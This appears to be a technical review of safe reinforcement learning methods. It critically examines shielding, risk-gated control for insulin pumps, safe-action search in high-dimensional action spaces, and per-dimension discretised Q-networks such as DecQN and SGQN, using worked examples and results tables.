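| Obstacle (16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle (20) | 401 | gave up | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Evade (8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
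| Intercept (10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept (16,1) | 49,235 | gave up | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The paper's abstract reports shields for environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other methods can handle, but the largest full model with a listed size has 49,235 states, about five times the largest that the single shield could handle. The gain may be greater in the biggest Evade task, where the program stopped before it had counted the full model's states.

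Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that no permitted action leads to an unsafe state, but their proof does not guarantee that at least one action is always permitted. Suppose a robot cannot tell whether it is in corridor A, where turning right is fatal, or corridor B, where turning left is fatal, and the two corridors belong to different submodels. The shield for A's submodel allows only left and the shield for B's allows only right, so the robot has no permitted turn. A single shield would have kept the robot out of this situation, because it is computed over the support {A, B} as a whole.

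This did not cause any violations in the experiments. Agents with divided shields reached the goal in 75 percent of training runs, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield. After training, both kinds of agents reached it in 95 percent of runs. The researchers chose the divisions by hand, mostly by cutting the grid into quadrants. They suggest that a program could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them.

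### Predicting risk from recent history

A car or a human body has too many possible states to list, so an exact support is infeasible to compute. The alternative is to predict danger from recent observations, as *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does for an insulin pump and for simulated robots. The pump's controller receives glucose readings but does not observe meals or how much of the earlier insulin has yet to act.

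The controller summarises a window w of recent observations and actions. For the pump, this window covers 24 minutes. For each dose a, a learned model predicts a risk ρ̂(w, a) between 0 and 1 that glucose will soon leave the safe range. The safe action set contains the doses with a predicted risk of at most 0.25. If the set is empty, the controller takes the dose with the lowest predicted risk, as SQRL does.

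To choose within the safe set, the controller uses five task critics and a "gate" that mixes their highest and lowest estimates:

Q_gate(w, a) = (1 − ρ̂) × highest + ρ̂ × lowest

If the critics' estimates for a dose range from 4 to 10 and its risk is 0.2, its value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The gate is meant to make the controller more cautious as risk rises, but the safe set excludes any dose with a risk above 0.25. Unless the set is empty, the highest estimate therefore has a weight of at least 0.75, and the controller favours doses that one of the critics may have overrated.

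### The Bellman operator and its assumptions

For their theory, Liu and colleagues define an ideal Q-function that knows the complete history h and the true risk ρ(h, a) that the next glucose reading will be too low. A Bellman operator is the rule that turns one set of Q-values into the next. Theirs considers only safe actions at the next step:

(TQ)(h, a) = E[r + γ max Q(h′, a′)], over actions a′ with ρ(h′, a′) ≤ τ

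where E is the expected value and τ is the risk limit. The practical version replaces h with the window w and ρ with the estimate ρ̂. It also subtracts a penalty λ(ρ̂(w, a) − τ) from the reward.

Liu and colleagues bound the difference between the two resulting Q-functions by the sum of three terms. The first shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer, the second depends on how well the designer chose λ, and the third shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. But the proof does not cover the case where a small error moves an action across the risk limit. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and the best action, worth 10, has a true risk of 0.249 that the model estimates as 0.251. The controller then rejects that action and may have to take one worth 2.

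The exponential term relies on "exponential forgetting", the assumption that older observations quickly stop mattering. The assumption is plausible for glucose, though 24 minutes is short compared with the hours over which a meal and a dose of insulin act. It fails for the robot if the red door was the last clue and has dropped out of the window.

A further result is that the chosen action's true risk exceeds the limit by at most a small error. This assumes that, with enough data, ρ̂(w, a) comes close to ρ(h, a) for every history and action. But ρ̂ receives only the window, so the assumption rules out the failure that partial observability causes, in which the window leaves out information that affects the risk. For example, once the red door is no longer in the window, ρ̂ settles at 0.03 however much data there is, while the true risk in B is 1.

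### Results for glucose and navigation

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on ten simulated adults and ten simulated adolescents for 14 days each. The table shows the percentage of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, below that range and above it. PID is a standard feedback controller, and the belief planner maintains an explicit belief about the hidden state.

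| Method | Adults: in range | Adults: below | Adults: above | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: below | Adolescents: above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk gating | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| Belief planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |

Risk gating kept glucose in range the longest in both groups. It also took 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for the belief planner. But the theory counts only low glucose as a violation, and adults spent almost twice as long below 70 mg/dL with risk gating as with PPO. The differences between methods are also modest compared with the variation between patients. Among adults with risk gating, time in range had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

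How much the learned risk model contributed to the result is unclear, because the controller also had hand-written rules that stopped insulin when glucose was low or falling, and a rule-based teacher chose its early actions. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.998 with the risk score calculated from the next glucose reading, but this is an easy test because glucose changes little in the three minutes between readings. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation measures agreement with the controller's own target, not with an independent medical standard.

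In a Safety Gym navigation task, risk gating cut the average safety cost from PPO's 110 to 37, but it also cut the reward from 11.4 to 5.4. Two methods based on cost budgets had lower costs, at 26 and 6, but earned slightly negative rewards. In a second task, risk gating cut the cost from 278 to 106, and several other methods had lower costs and rewards than risk gating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their summary and risk estimate cannot in general replace a full belief.

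### What a learned memory can miss

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each observation, so it does not need a fixed window and could in principle remember the red door indefinitely. World models such as the one in the image version of *RECREG* keep a similar internal state, called a latent state. For safety, two histories should share a latent state only if each action is as dangerous after one as after the other. Training does not guarantee this, because a network can predict most images well without storing a rare clue. Memory also cannot supply a clue that never reached the sensors.

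Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 degrees Celsius. A safety filter trained with colour and infrared images succeeded in all 20 trials, while one trained only with colour images failed in 85 percent of them. This failure was hard to predict from classification accuracy. A simple classifier could tell whether the wax was too hot 87 percent of the time from colour images and 97 percent of the time from infrared. But most of the examples were safe, and when safe and unsafe examples counted equally, the accuracy with colour images fell to 63 percent.

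In the other experiment by Kim and colleagues, the robot tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera can detect a spill but cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the risk at below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once. Using the touch sensor during training or recalibrating the risk threshold made the robot safer when it relied on the camera alone, but also more cautious.

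Recalibration can also hide a filter's failure to detect one kind of hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a ball in a maze with a block that appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. The filters were calibrated to accept only a set share of all hazardous actions. A filter that uses only the measurements still meets this limit, but it accepts a much larger share of the hazards caused by the block.

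## Finding safe actions among many action dimensions

A robot that knows its exact state still has to find a safe action. The car at the traffic light had three actions, so a program could test them all. A robot arm sets several joints at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of joints.

### Checking, finding and describing

Testing every action shows whether a particular action is safe, whether any safe action exists, and which actions make up the whole safe set. When there are too many actions to test, these become separate problems, some much harder than others.

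Checking one proposed action takes one evaluation of the safety critic, however many joints the robot has. Finding a safe action requires a search, which can fail even when safe actions exist. Action masking requires a description of the whole set of safe actions, which is even harder to obtain.

Some shields, such as those in *Recovery RL* and *RECREG*, only check the action that the task policy proposes and switch to a backup policy if that action fails the check. Extra joints therefore add little computation. However, the robot interrupts its task even when a slightly different action would have been safe, and the backup policy's action may also exceed the risk threshold.

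A robot arm with seven joints and 11 possible settings per joint has 11⁷, or 19,487,171, possible actions. A critic that evaluates a million actions per second would need more than 19 seconds to check them all for each decision. If each check instead simulated 512 futures of 30 steps, the numbers used in the image experiments by Goodall and Belardinelli, a single decision would take about 3 × 10¹¹ simulated steps. One more setting per joint would increase the number of actions by 84 percent, and an eighth joint would multiply it by 11.

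Current robots have far larger action spaces. In *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026), a two-armed humanoid uses 54 joints and commits to 16 steps of movement at a time, so each decision consists of 864 numbers. With only three settings for each number, there would be about 10⁴¹² possible decisions.

One way to shorten the list of actions is to move one joint at a time. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) did this for a simulated arm, with each motor going forwards, backwards or staying still. For seven joints, this reduces 3⁷ = 2,187 actions to 15. An arm can still reach any position through a series of such moves, but the paper warns that a humanoid may need to move several joints at once because gravity acts on it while it moves them one by one. A humanoid that stumbles may have to move its hip, knee and ankle together, in which case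 the full list contains a safe action but the short list doesn't.

### Keeping only the actions in the data

Another way to shorten the list is to drop every action that nobody has used. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for mechanical ventilators, which breathe for patients in intensive care. A ventilator has six main settings, including breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the share of oxygen. Doctors divided each setting into ranges, which gave 26,880 combinations. *IntelliLung* kept only the 1,870 combinations (about 7 percent) that appeared in the records of 12,572 patients.

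They argue that excluding combinations missing from the records removes unsafe ones, because doctors avoid them. For example, very small breaths with little oxygen could deprive the organs of oxygen. But a combination can also be missing because few patients need it. If doctors would use a combination for one patient in 10,000, there is a 28 percent chance that it never appears among 12,572 patients. Local habits could also keep a harmless combination out of the records.

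Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may propose unsafe actions if the records contain them. The same 1,870 combinations are also available for every patient, whatever their condition, so a pressure that one patient needed remains an option for another whose lungs it could injure.

The restriction is easier to defend as a way of handling the agent's ignorance. The agent learns only from records and cannot try anything new, so it has no evidence about combinations missing from those records. Yousuf and colleagues point out that the agent may overestimate the value of these combinations and therefore choose them. Removing them prevents this error but also excludes any that would have helped.

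Ranges cause a further problem, because someone has to turn the chosen range back into an exact setting. Yousuf and colleagues took a policy trained on exact settings, converted its choices into ranges and back, and scored how closely the results resembled doctors' choices. The original policy scored −0.38, where higher is better. Using the most common value in each range lowered the score to −36, and picking a value at random lowered it to −2,453. They therefore also adapted two learning algorithms to work with exact settings. One produced the policy with the best estimated outcomes of all those they tested, but that policy also differed most from the doctors' choices. All the estimates come from past records, and no patient was treated with any of the policies.

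### Why random sampling fails

If a program cannot evaluate every action, it can evaluate a random sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2018) reports that this worked well for a simulated arm with four action dimensions. The program drew 16 actions at random and chose the one with the highest Q-value.

Finding a safe action by random sampling gets much harder as the number of action dimensions grows. Suppose an action is safe only if every dimension falls in the safe half of its range. With four dimensions, one action in 16 is safe, so 16 samples contain a safe one 64 percent of the time. With 12 dimensions, only one in 2¹² = 4,096 is safe, and 32 samples contain a safe one less than 1 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of finding one would take about 12,300 samples.

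A failed search also gives little information about how many actions are safe. If all 32 samples are unsafe, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that less than 9 percent of actions are safe. In the 12-dimensional example, the true share is 0.02 percent, but a state where 5 percent of actions were safe could easily give the same result.

Searching only some of the actions is often less of a problem for reward than for safety. An action that earns 95 percent of the best possible reward is usually good enough. *Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) reports good results from searching only about log n of n actions at a time, including on a simulated robot with six joints and 4,096 actions. But if a program finds no safe action, it has to take an unsafe one or rely on a backup policy.

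Sampling from a trained policy is far more efficient, because the policy has learned which movements work well together. If the policy puts each of the 12 dimensions in the safe half with probability 0.9, then 28 percent of its proposals are safe, and eight samples contain a safe one 93 percent of the time. *Q-Learning in enormous action spaces via amortized approximate maximization* (2020) trains a network to make such proposals and takes the one with the highest Q-value. Robotics researchers still use this approach. In *SeeQ* (2026), a critic scores several movements proposed by a policy, and the robot carries out the selected one.

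This approach is weak because the samples resemble one another. A driving policy trained to arrive quickly may propose eight slightly different ways of accelerating when the only safe action is to brake. In an unfamiliar state where one proposal in 1,000 is safe, 32 samples would include a safe one only 3 percent of the time. The samples also provide no information about safe actions that the policy never proposes.

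### Searching a learned Q-function

A program can also use the Q-function to guide its search. The cross-entropy method does this by sampling actions in rounds. In *QT-Opt*, a system for robotic grasping, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) draw 64 actions, keep the six with the highest Q-values, fit a bell curve to those six and draw another 64 from it, for a total of 128 evaluations. Each action consists of eight numbers that control the gripper's movement, its opening and closing, and when to stop. The robot grasped 96 percent of objects it had not seen before. Training requires the same search for every target value, which Kalashnikov and colleagues computed with 1,000 parallel jobs.

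The cross-entropy method is not guaranteed to find the action with the highest Q-value. Kalashnikov and colleagues describe it as "moderately robust" to local peaks in low-dimensional problems. To find safe actions, the program can search for low danger instead of high reward. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and three of the best six samples go left and three go right, the centre of the fitted curve sends the robot straight at the obstacle. The program therefore has to check the exact action the robot will take.

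Restricting the shape of the Q-function makes the search easier. Normalised advantage functions (NAF) use a quadratic:

Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ (a − μ(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − μ(s))

Networks output the peak value V(s), the best action μ(s) and a positive definite matrix P(s) that sets how quickly the value falls away from the peak, so the program can read off the best action without searching. A safety critic can use the same quadratic formula with a plus sign, so that danger is lowest at μ(s). The safe actions then form an ellipsoid, which a formula describes completely.

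Input-convex networks allow more shapes. Their output is convex in the action, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. A standard solver can therefore find the action with the lowest estimated danger, and if that danger exceeds the threshold, every action is unsafe by the critic's estimate.

But a convex safety critic cannot mark driving into the obstacle as dangerous without also marking at least one of the safe routes around it as dangerous. Let steering left be −1, straight ahead 0 and right 1. Convexity requires the danger of going straight to be at most the average of the other two. If left and right each have a danger of 0.02, the critic must give driving into the obstacle a danger of 0.02 or less. Kalashnikov and colleagues similarly rejected such restrictions for grasping, because reaching towards either of two objects can be good while reaching into the gap between them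 is bad.

Mixed-integer optimisation works with an ordinary network if each unit outputs the larger of its input and zero. It adds a yes-or-no variable for each unit to record which of the two the unit outputs. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is a linear function of the action, which is easy to optimise. CAQL (continuous action Q-learning) finds the highest Q-value this way. If a safety critic of the same type is added as a constraint, the solver either finds the best action that satisfies it or proves that none does. A network with 200 units has up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations of these variables. Solvers can rule out large groups of them at once, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of units, which is a problem for a robot that must act 30 times a second.

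A learned actor is much faster because it needs only one evaluation at run time. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a program can evaluate a continuous Q-function at only finitely many points, so researchers train a second network, the actor, to output a good action. Training adjusts the actor in whatever direction increases the Q-value, but it may learn to output an action at a local peak instead of the best action. Kalashnikov and colleagues also call such methods "notoriously unstable". The recovery policy in *Recovery RL* is a learned actor.

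| Method | Finds the highest learned Q-value? | Finds an action that passes the safety critic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy search | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed, and failure does not prove that none exists |
| Quadratic Q-function | Yes, by formula | Yes, if the safe set is an ellipsoid |
| Input-convex Q-function | Yes, with a solver | Yes, if the safe set is convex |
| Mixed-integer optimisation | Yes, if the solver finishes | Yes, or proves that none exists, if the solver finishes |
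| Learned actor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed, and failure does not prove that none exists |

These guarantees concern the learned critic, which may be wrong about the real danger. A more thorough search can even be less safe, because it can find an action whose danger the critic underestimates. In the earlier example, at least one of ten dangerous actions passed the safety test 67 percent of the time, and with 32 such actions this rises to 97 percent. These figures assume independent errors. Similar actions tend to have similar errors, but a solver that searches the whole action space will still find the critic's worst mistake.

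### The latent Q-barrier shield

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, combine sampling from a policy with a learned safety critic. Their agent faces new tasks after training has ended. It adapts by taking its history of actions, rewards and costs as input, while its network parameters stay fixed. Each episode has a cost budget, and the shield compares what is left of it with the predicted future cost of each candidate action:

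margin = remaining budget − predicted future cost

When actions are continuous, the shield draws eight candidates from the policy, and a pessimistic ensemble of four critics predicts the cost of each from a latent state. The "hard" version removes every candidate with a negative margin. If none is left, it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The "soft" version, which Kwon and colleagues use by default, gives a candidate a weight of 1 if its margin is at least zero and e^margin otherwise, then samples one in proportion to the weights.

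For example, suppose the remaining budget is 5 and three candidates have predicted costs of 3, 5 and 7. Their weights are 1, 1 and e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the shield picks the third 6 percent of the time, even though that candidate is predicted to exceed the budget. If all the candidates exceed the budget by the same amount, their weights are equal and the shield has no effect.

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how much the margin can shrink in one step. If m is the margin of the chosen action and m′ is the largest margin among the candidates at the next step, then

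m′ ≥ m − Δ − Lp

The Bellman error Δ is how much the critic underestimated the cost of the chosen action, compared with the cost just incurred plus the lowest predicted cost among the next candidate actions. The term Lp accounts for errors in a learned model of how the latent state changes, where p is the largest error in the predicted latent state and L limits how fast the critic's estimates change with that state. With m = 2, Δ = 0.5, L = 10 and p = 0.05, the next margin is at least 1.

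The theorem takes the next set of candidate actions as given. If the policy proposes eight actions with high predicted costs, even the lowest of those costs is high and Δ grows, so the bound does not rule out an unlucky set of candidates.

Adding up the steps gives a bound for a whole episode. If the margin is not negative at the start, the agent can exceed its budget by at most the sum of all the errors, plus the amount by which each action's predicted cost exceeds the lowest among the candidates. In the running tasks, which last 200 steps and have budgets of up to 5, an average error of 0.025 per step would allow a total cost of twice the largest budget. In a related test of the Bellman error, the critic's estimate was too low in 10 to 30 percent of steps. Kwon and colleagues state that their analysis does not certify that the running system is safe.

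The shield in the experiments is also less strict than the one in the theorem. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before computing the margin. With a factor of 1.5, an action whose predicted cost is 40 percent above the remaining budget gets no penalty.

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on five tasks by comparing a shielded agent with an unshielded agent of the same type, called SCARED. In a gridworld and two navigation tasks, the agent could not see the goal or the obstacles, which were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in the tests. In the other two, simulated robots called Ant and HalfCheetah had to run at speeds they had not practised. The table shows averages over 100 test tasks.

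| Task | Return without shield | Return with shield | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In the navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs for the first one or two episodes, then 20 to 25 percent lower costs than SCARED. It mostly stayed within its budget, except when the budget was close to zero. The improvement did not last when the agent ran for much longer than in training. In one navigation task, the average cost rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100. In the other, the return fell from 0.91 to 0.05.

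In the gridworld, Kwon and colleagues also compared the barrier with a rule that penalises all predicted cost, even cost within the budget. At the standard setting, the barrier had a higher return (0.77 versus 0.63) and a slightly lower cost. Neither rule was better at every penalty strength.

### Do more candidates help?

Kwon and colleagues repeated the tests with 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates. The number made little difference in the navigation tasks. In the running tasks, which have more action dimensions, larger sets raised both return and cost under the hard shield. The pattern was less consistent with the soft shield. The higher cost may partly come from the selection effect described above, because when no candidate passes, the hard shield takes the lowest of 32 noisy estimates instead of the lowest of four.

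They also measured how often at least one candidate passed the shield's test while some budget remained, using up to 16 candidates.

| Task | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point navigation | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Car navigation | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Ant | 97.1% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 78.5% | 79.7% | 79.3% | 79.5% |

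If each HalfCheetah candidate passed independently 78.5 percent of the time, at least one of four candidates would pass in 99.8 percent of decisions. The actual share hardly changes between one candidate and 16, so in about a fifth of decisions almost every action the policy proposes fails the test. Those states may have no safe action, the critic may be too pessimistic, or the policy may not propose the safe actions that exist. Testing more proposals from the same policy cannot show which explanation is right.

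Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield is overcautious in HalfCheetah because latent prediction errors are larger there than in the other four tasks. But the theorem depends on how much those errors change the estimated cost, and that change was smallest in HalfCheetah. This casts some doubt on their explanation, though the comparison is rough because the critics' scales may differ between tasks.

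### Learning from a policy assumed to be safe

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, avoid computing a safe action set. They assume that someone supplies a behaviour policy that never leaves the safe states, such as a controller with some randomness added. The agent learns from this policy's experience, so it need not visit an unsafe state during training. Its target value favours actions that the behaviour policy would take:

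y = r + γλ ln Σ_a′ π_b(a′ | s′) exp(Q(s′, a′) / λ)

Here π_b is the behaviour policy and λ sets how far the agent may depart from it. The target is close to the average value under the behaviour policy when λ is large, and close to the highest Q-value when λ is small. The learned policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π_b(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / λ).

This formula could give a strong guarantee when actions are discrete. If π_b gives an action zero probability, so does the learned policy. Any sequence of events possible under the learned policy is then also possible under π_b, so if π_b can never reach an unsafe state, neither can the learned policy. The argument requires π_b's risk to be exactly zero, because the learned policy may often take a dangerous action that π_b takes only occasionally.

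Lim and colleagues lose this guarantee because they mix a little uniform randomness into π_b within the formula to keep the mathematics well defined. Suppose π_b always brakes in some state, and the mixture gives accelerating a probability of 0.01. If the network overestimates the value of accelerating so that it exceeds the value of braking by 5λ, the learned policy accelerates 60 percent of the time. The network can make this error because the agent has no data on what happens when it accelerates in that state.

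With continuous actions, Lim and colleagues replace the sum with an average over actions sampled from the behaviour policy, so the amount of computation depends on the number of samples rather than the number of possible actions. But they add Gaussian noise to the behaviour policy, which gives every action some probability, so the policy can be strictly safe only if every possible action is safe. They acknowledge that, in practice, their formulation allows a small probability of visiting unsafe states.

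The method also leaves the hardest part, identifying the safe actions, to whoever designs the behaviour policy. In a test on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice, one version of the behaviour policy gave zero probability to every action that leads into a hole. Designing that policy amounts to writing out the safe action set by hand.

In the other test, the agent used a single force to balance a pole on a cart. Lim and colleagues counted any tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. With a behaviour policy based on a standard controller, their agent learned to balance the pole for the full 500 steps, and it had the smallest maximum tilt among the agents that did so. In the two versions that combined continuous actions with a behaviour policy learned from recorded data, it was overly cautious and performed poorly. Neither test had more than one action dimension, so the results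 do not show whether the method would work for a robot with many joints.

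## Discretising each action dimension separately

A decoupled Q-network avoids listing every combination of joint settings by giving each action dimension its own values and averaging them:

Q(s, a) = (1/d) Σ_i Q_i(s, a_i)

Here d is the number of action dimensions and a_i is the setting in dimension i. With 12 dimensions and 9 bins in each, the network needs 12 × 9 = 108 outputs. An ordinary Q-network would need one output for each joint action, which is 9¹², or about 2.8 × 10¹¹, outputs.

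The average also makes the best action easy to find. Changing one joint's setting changes only that joint's term, so the agent can pick the best bin for each joint separately. If one joint's bins are worth 2, 5 and 3 and another's are worth 1, 0 and 4, the best action combines the second bin with the third, for a value of (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The training target uses the same shortcut:

y = r + γ (1/d) Σ_i max Q_i(s′, a_i′)

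Discretising each action dimension separately works well for reward but poorly for safety, because whether one joint's setting is safe often depends on what the other joints do.

### From action branching to coarse-to-fine search

*Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev, 2017) proposed a shared network that splits into one branch per action dimension. For a simulated humanoid with 17 action dimensions and 33 bins in each, the network needed 561 outputs to cover 6.5 × 10²⁵ joint actions. On this task it outperformed DDPG, a standard algorithm with a learned actor, but DDPG did as well or better on simpler robots. When each dimension had a separate network, performance fell quickly as the number of dimensions grew. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) applies branching to traffic lights, with 49 options in each local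 branch and 41 in a global one.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, kept only the lowest and highest setting in each dimension, an approach called bang-bang control. If large actions are not penalised and the motion depends linearly on the action, the quantity an optimal controller maximises is also linear in the action, so its maximum lies at one end of the range. They tested two-valued policies in four learning algorithms, and on most tasks these did about as well as continuous policies, which had mostly learned to choose extremes anyway. Two settings are not enough when large actions are penalised, or when the only safe movement is a slow one. Abrupt switching also wears out real motors.

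*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) introduced DecQN, which combines two or three bins per dimension with the averaged Q-function. DecQN trains only the average to match the training target, whereas action branching trains each branch to match it. DecQN performed about as well as two leading actor-based algorithms on tasks with up to 38 action dimensions. With three bins per dimension, it needs 114 outputs for 38 dimensions, whereas ordinary Q-learning needs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ and ran out of memory on the larger tasks.

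Using few bins makes early exploration easier but movements jerky. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts with 2 bins per dimension and moves to 3, 5 and then 9 when returns stop improving. The network has outputs for all the bins from the start, and a mask hides the ones not yet in use. In tests that subtracted a penalty for large actions from the reward, the growing network reached higher final returns than a fixed two-bin network and explored better than a fixed nine-bin one. The agent can still take large actions if they earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty, so the penalty is not a safety limit.

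On models of human muscles with 39 action dimensions, the growing network overestimated its Q-values. Seyde and colleagues fixed this by enlarging the network and lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95. In a safety critic, a lower γ would discount distant dangers even more.

Coarse-to-Fine Q-Networks refine the action within each decision instead of over the course of training. *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Uruç and James, 2024) applies a version of this method to robot manipulation. The agent divides each dimension's range into five intervals, picks the one with the highest Q-value, and repeats the process twice, each time within the interval it just picked. These three levels give the precision of 125 bins with only 15 Q-values per dimension. At each level, the Q-values for one dimension depend on the intervals picked for all dimensions at the previous level.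 The method outperformed actor-based reinforcement learning across 20 simulated tasks, starting from 100 demonstrations of each, and learned tasks on a real robot within minutes.

### Selective Growing Q-Networks

In *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026) tried to add bins only where they would be useful. SGQN starts with only the two end bins and the middle bin active in each dimension, out of nine possible bins. Every 300 episodes, it activates the neighbours of every bin whose average Q-value is more than 85 percent of the best bin's. Every 50 episodes, it can remove bins with low values. The agent usually takes the highest-valued active bin in each dimension, but sometimes picks one at random.

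They compared SGQN with other methods on eight simulated control tasks, usually with seven training runs of a million steps each. The table shows average returns over the last 100 training episodes, with the number of action dimensions in brackets. MPO and PPO are standard algorithms, here restricted to bang-bang actions, and CQN is the coarse-to-fine method.

| Task | SGQN | Earlier SGQN | Growing | MPO | PPO | DecQN | CQN |
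| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah Run (6) | 788 | 741 | 603 | 648 | 515 | 172 | 179 |
| Fish Swim (5) | 715 | 662 | 561 | 485 | 193 | 80 | 79 |
| Hopper Hop (4) | 257 | 63 | 174 | 203 | 27 | 1 | 10 |
| Quadruped Walk (12) | 924 | 901 | 739 | 812 | 396 | 168 | 179 |
| Reacher Easy (2) | 962 | 967 | 966 | 959 | 754 | 182 | 168 |
| Reacher Hard (2) | 951 | 924 | 953 | 943 | no data | 9 | 11 |
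| Walker Run (6) | 713 | 710 | 585 | 738 | 258 | 119 | 144 |
| Walker Walk (6) | 957 | 941 | 948 | 967 | 548 | 389 | 413 |

SGQN had the highest return on four tasks and came within 1.1 percent of the best on three others. On Walker Run it was 3.4 percent behind bang-bang MPO.

The selective grid did not cause these results. The average Q-values of the nine bins typically differed by only 0.5 to 2.9 percent, depending on the task, so nearly every bin passed the 85 percent test. In every run, the grid grew from three bins to seven and then nine, just as it would have without selection. Pruning was slightly more selective. Of the bins it removed, 29 percent were in the lowest-valued fifth, whereas 18 percent would be expected if bins were removed at random.

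Nooranbakht and colleagues also changed one part of SGQN at a time, with five runs per version.

| Version | Fish Swim | Hopper Hop | Quadruped Walk | Walker Run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 718 | 254 | 927 | 713 |
| No pruning | 726 | 255 | 928 | 710 |
| Growth without selection | 718 | 254 | 926 | 713 |
| All nine bins from the start | 722 | 252 | 818 | 684 |
| Softmax choice of bins | 508 | 0 | 250 | 547 |

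Removing selection or pruning made almost no difference. Starting with all nine bins lowered the average on two tasks because three runs went badly. A coarse start therefore seems to prevent occasional failures, but the experiments did not include a grid that stayed at three bins, so they don't show whether growing the grid helps. Starting with five or seven bins lowered the return on Hopper Hop and raised it on Walker Run, so the best starting point also varied by task.

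The largest drop came from softmax selection, which picks each bin with a probability that increases with its Q-value. Because the Q-values are so similar, softmax chooses almost at random unless it is carefully tuned. Nooranbakht and colleagues did not tune it separately. Their earlier version of SGQN used softmax and still reached 710 on Walker Run.

It is also unclear why SGQN outperformed the other methods. SGQN updated its network after every step, while DecQN and the growing network updated theirs every eight steps. It also differed in its network design, how it sampled past experience and how it set the initial values of new bins. DecQN and the growing network kept an exploration rate of 10 percent, while SGQN's fell to 1 percent. The returns come from training episodes, so the extra random actions could have lowered the other methods' scores even if their policies were equally good.

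Some of the baselines are weak for other reasons. CQN learned from images, while the other methods received exact measurements of the state. DecQN's return of 172 on Cheetah Run is hard to reconcile with the strong results Seyde and colleagues reported on tasks from the same collection. Nooranbakht and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune DecQN or investigate its low scores, and they do not attribute SGQN's advantage to any single component.

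### Two motors on one power supply

A decoupled safety critic would estimate the danger of a joint action by averaging one term per action dimension, so the agent could find the least dangerous action by picking the bin with the lowest term in each dimension. If that action's estimated danger exceeds the risk threshold ε, so does that of every other joint action. The agent therefore needs only 108 values to check whether any of the 2.8 × 10¹¹ joint actions has an estimated danger within the threshold.

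However, the agent cannot compare a single joint's danger term with ε. Only the average of the terms is meaningful, because adding 1 to one joint's term and subtracting 1 from another's leaves the average unchanged. To find the best task action within the limit, the agent has to divide the allowed danger among the joints, which is a version of the knapsack problem. If it rounds each danger term up to one of 1,000 levels, it can solve the problem for 12 joints and 9 bins in about 108,000 steps. The bigger difficulty is that an average of separate terms may not be able to represent the danger correctly.

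Suppose two motors share a power supply. Each can run at 0, 0.5 or 1 times its full power, and the supply fails if their settings, a₁ and a₂, add up to more than 1.

| | a₂ = 0 | a₂ = 0.5 | a₂ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ = 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| a₁ = 0.5 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| a₁ = 1 | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

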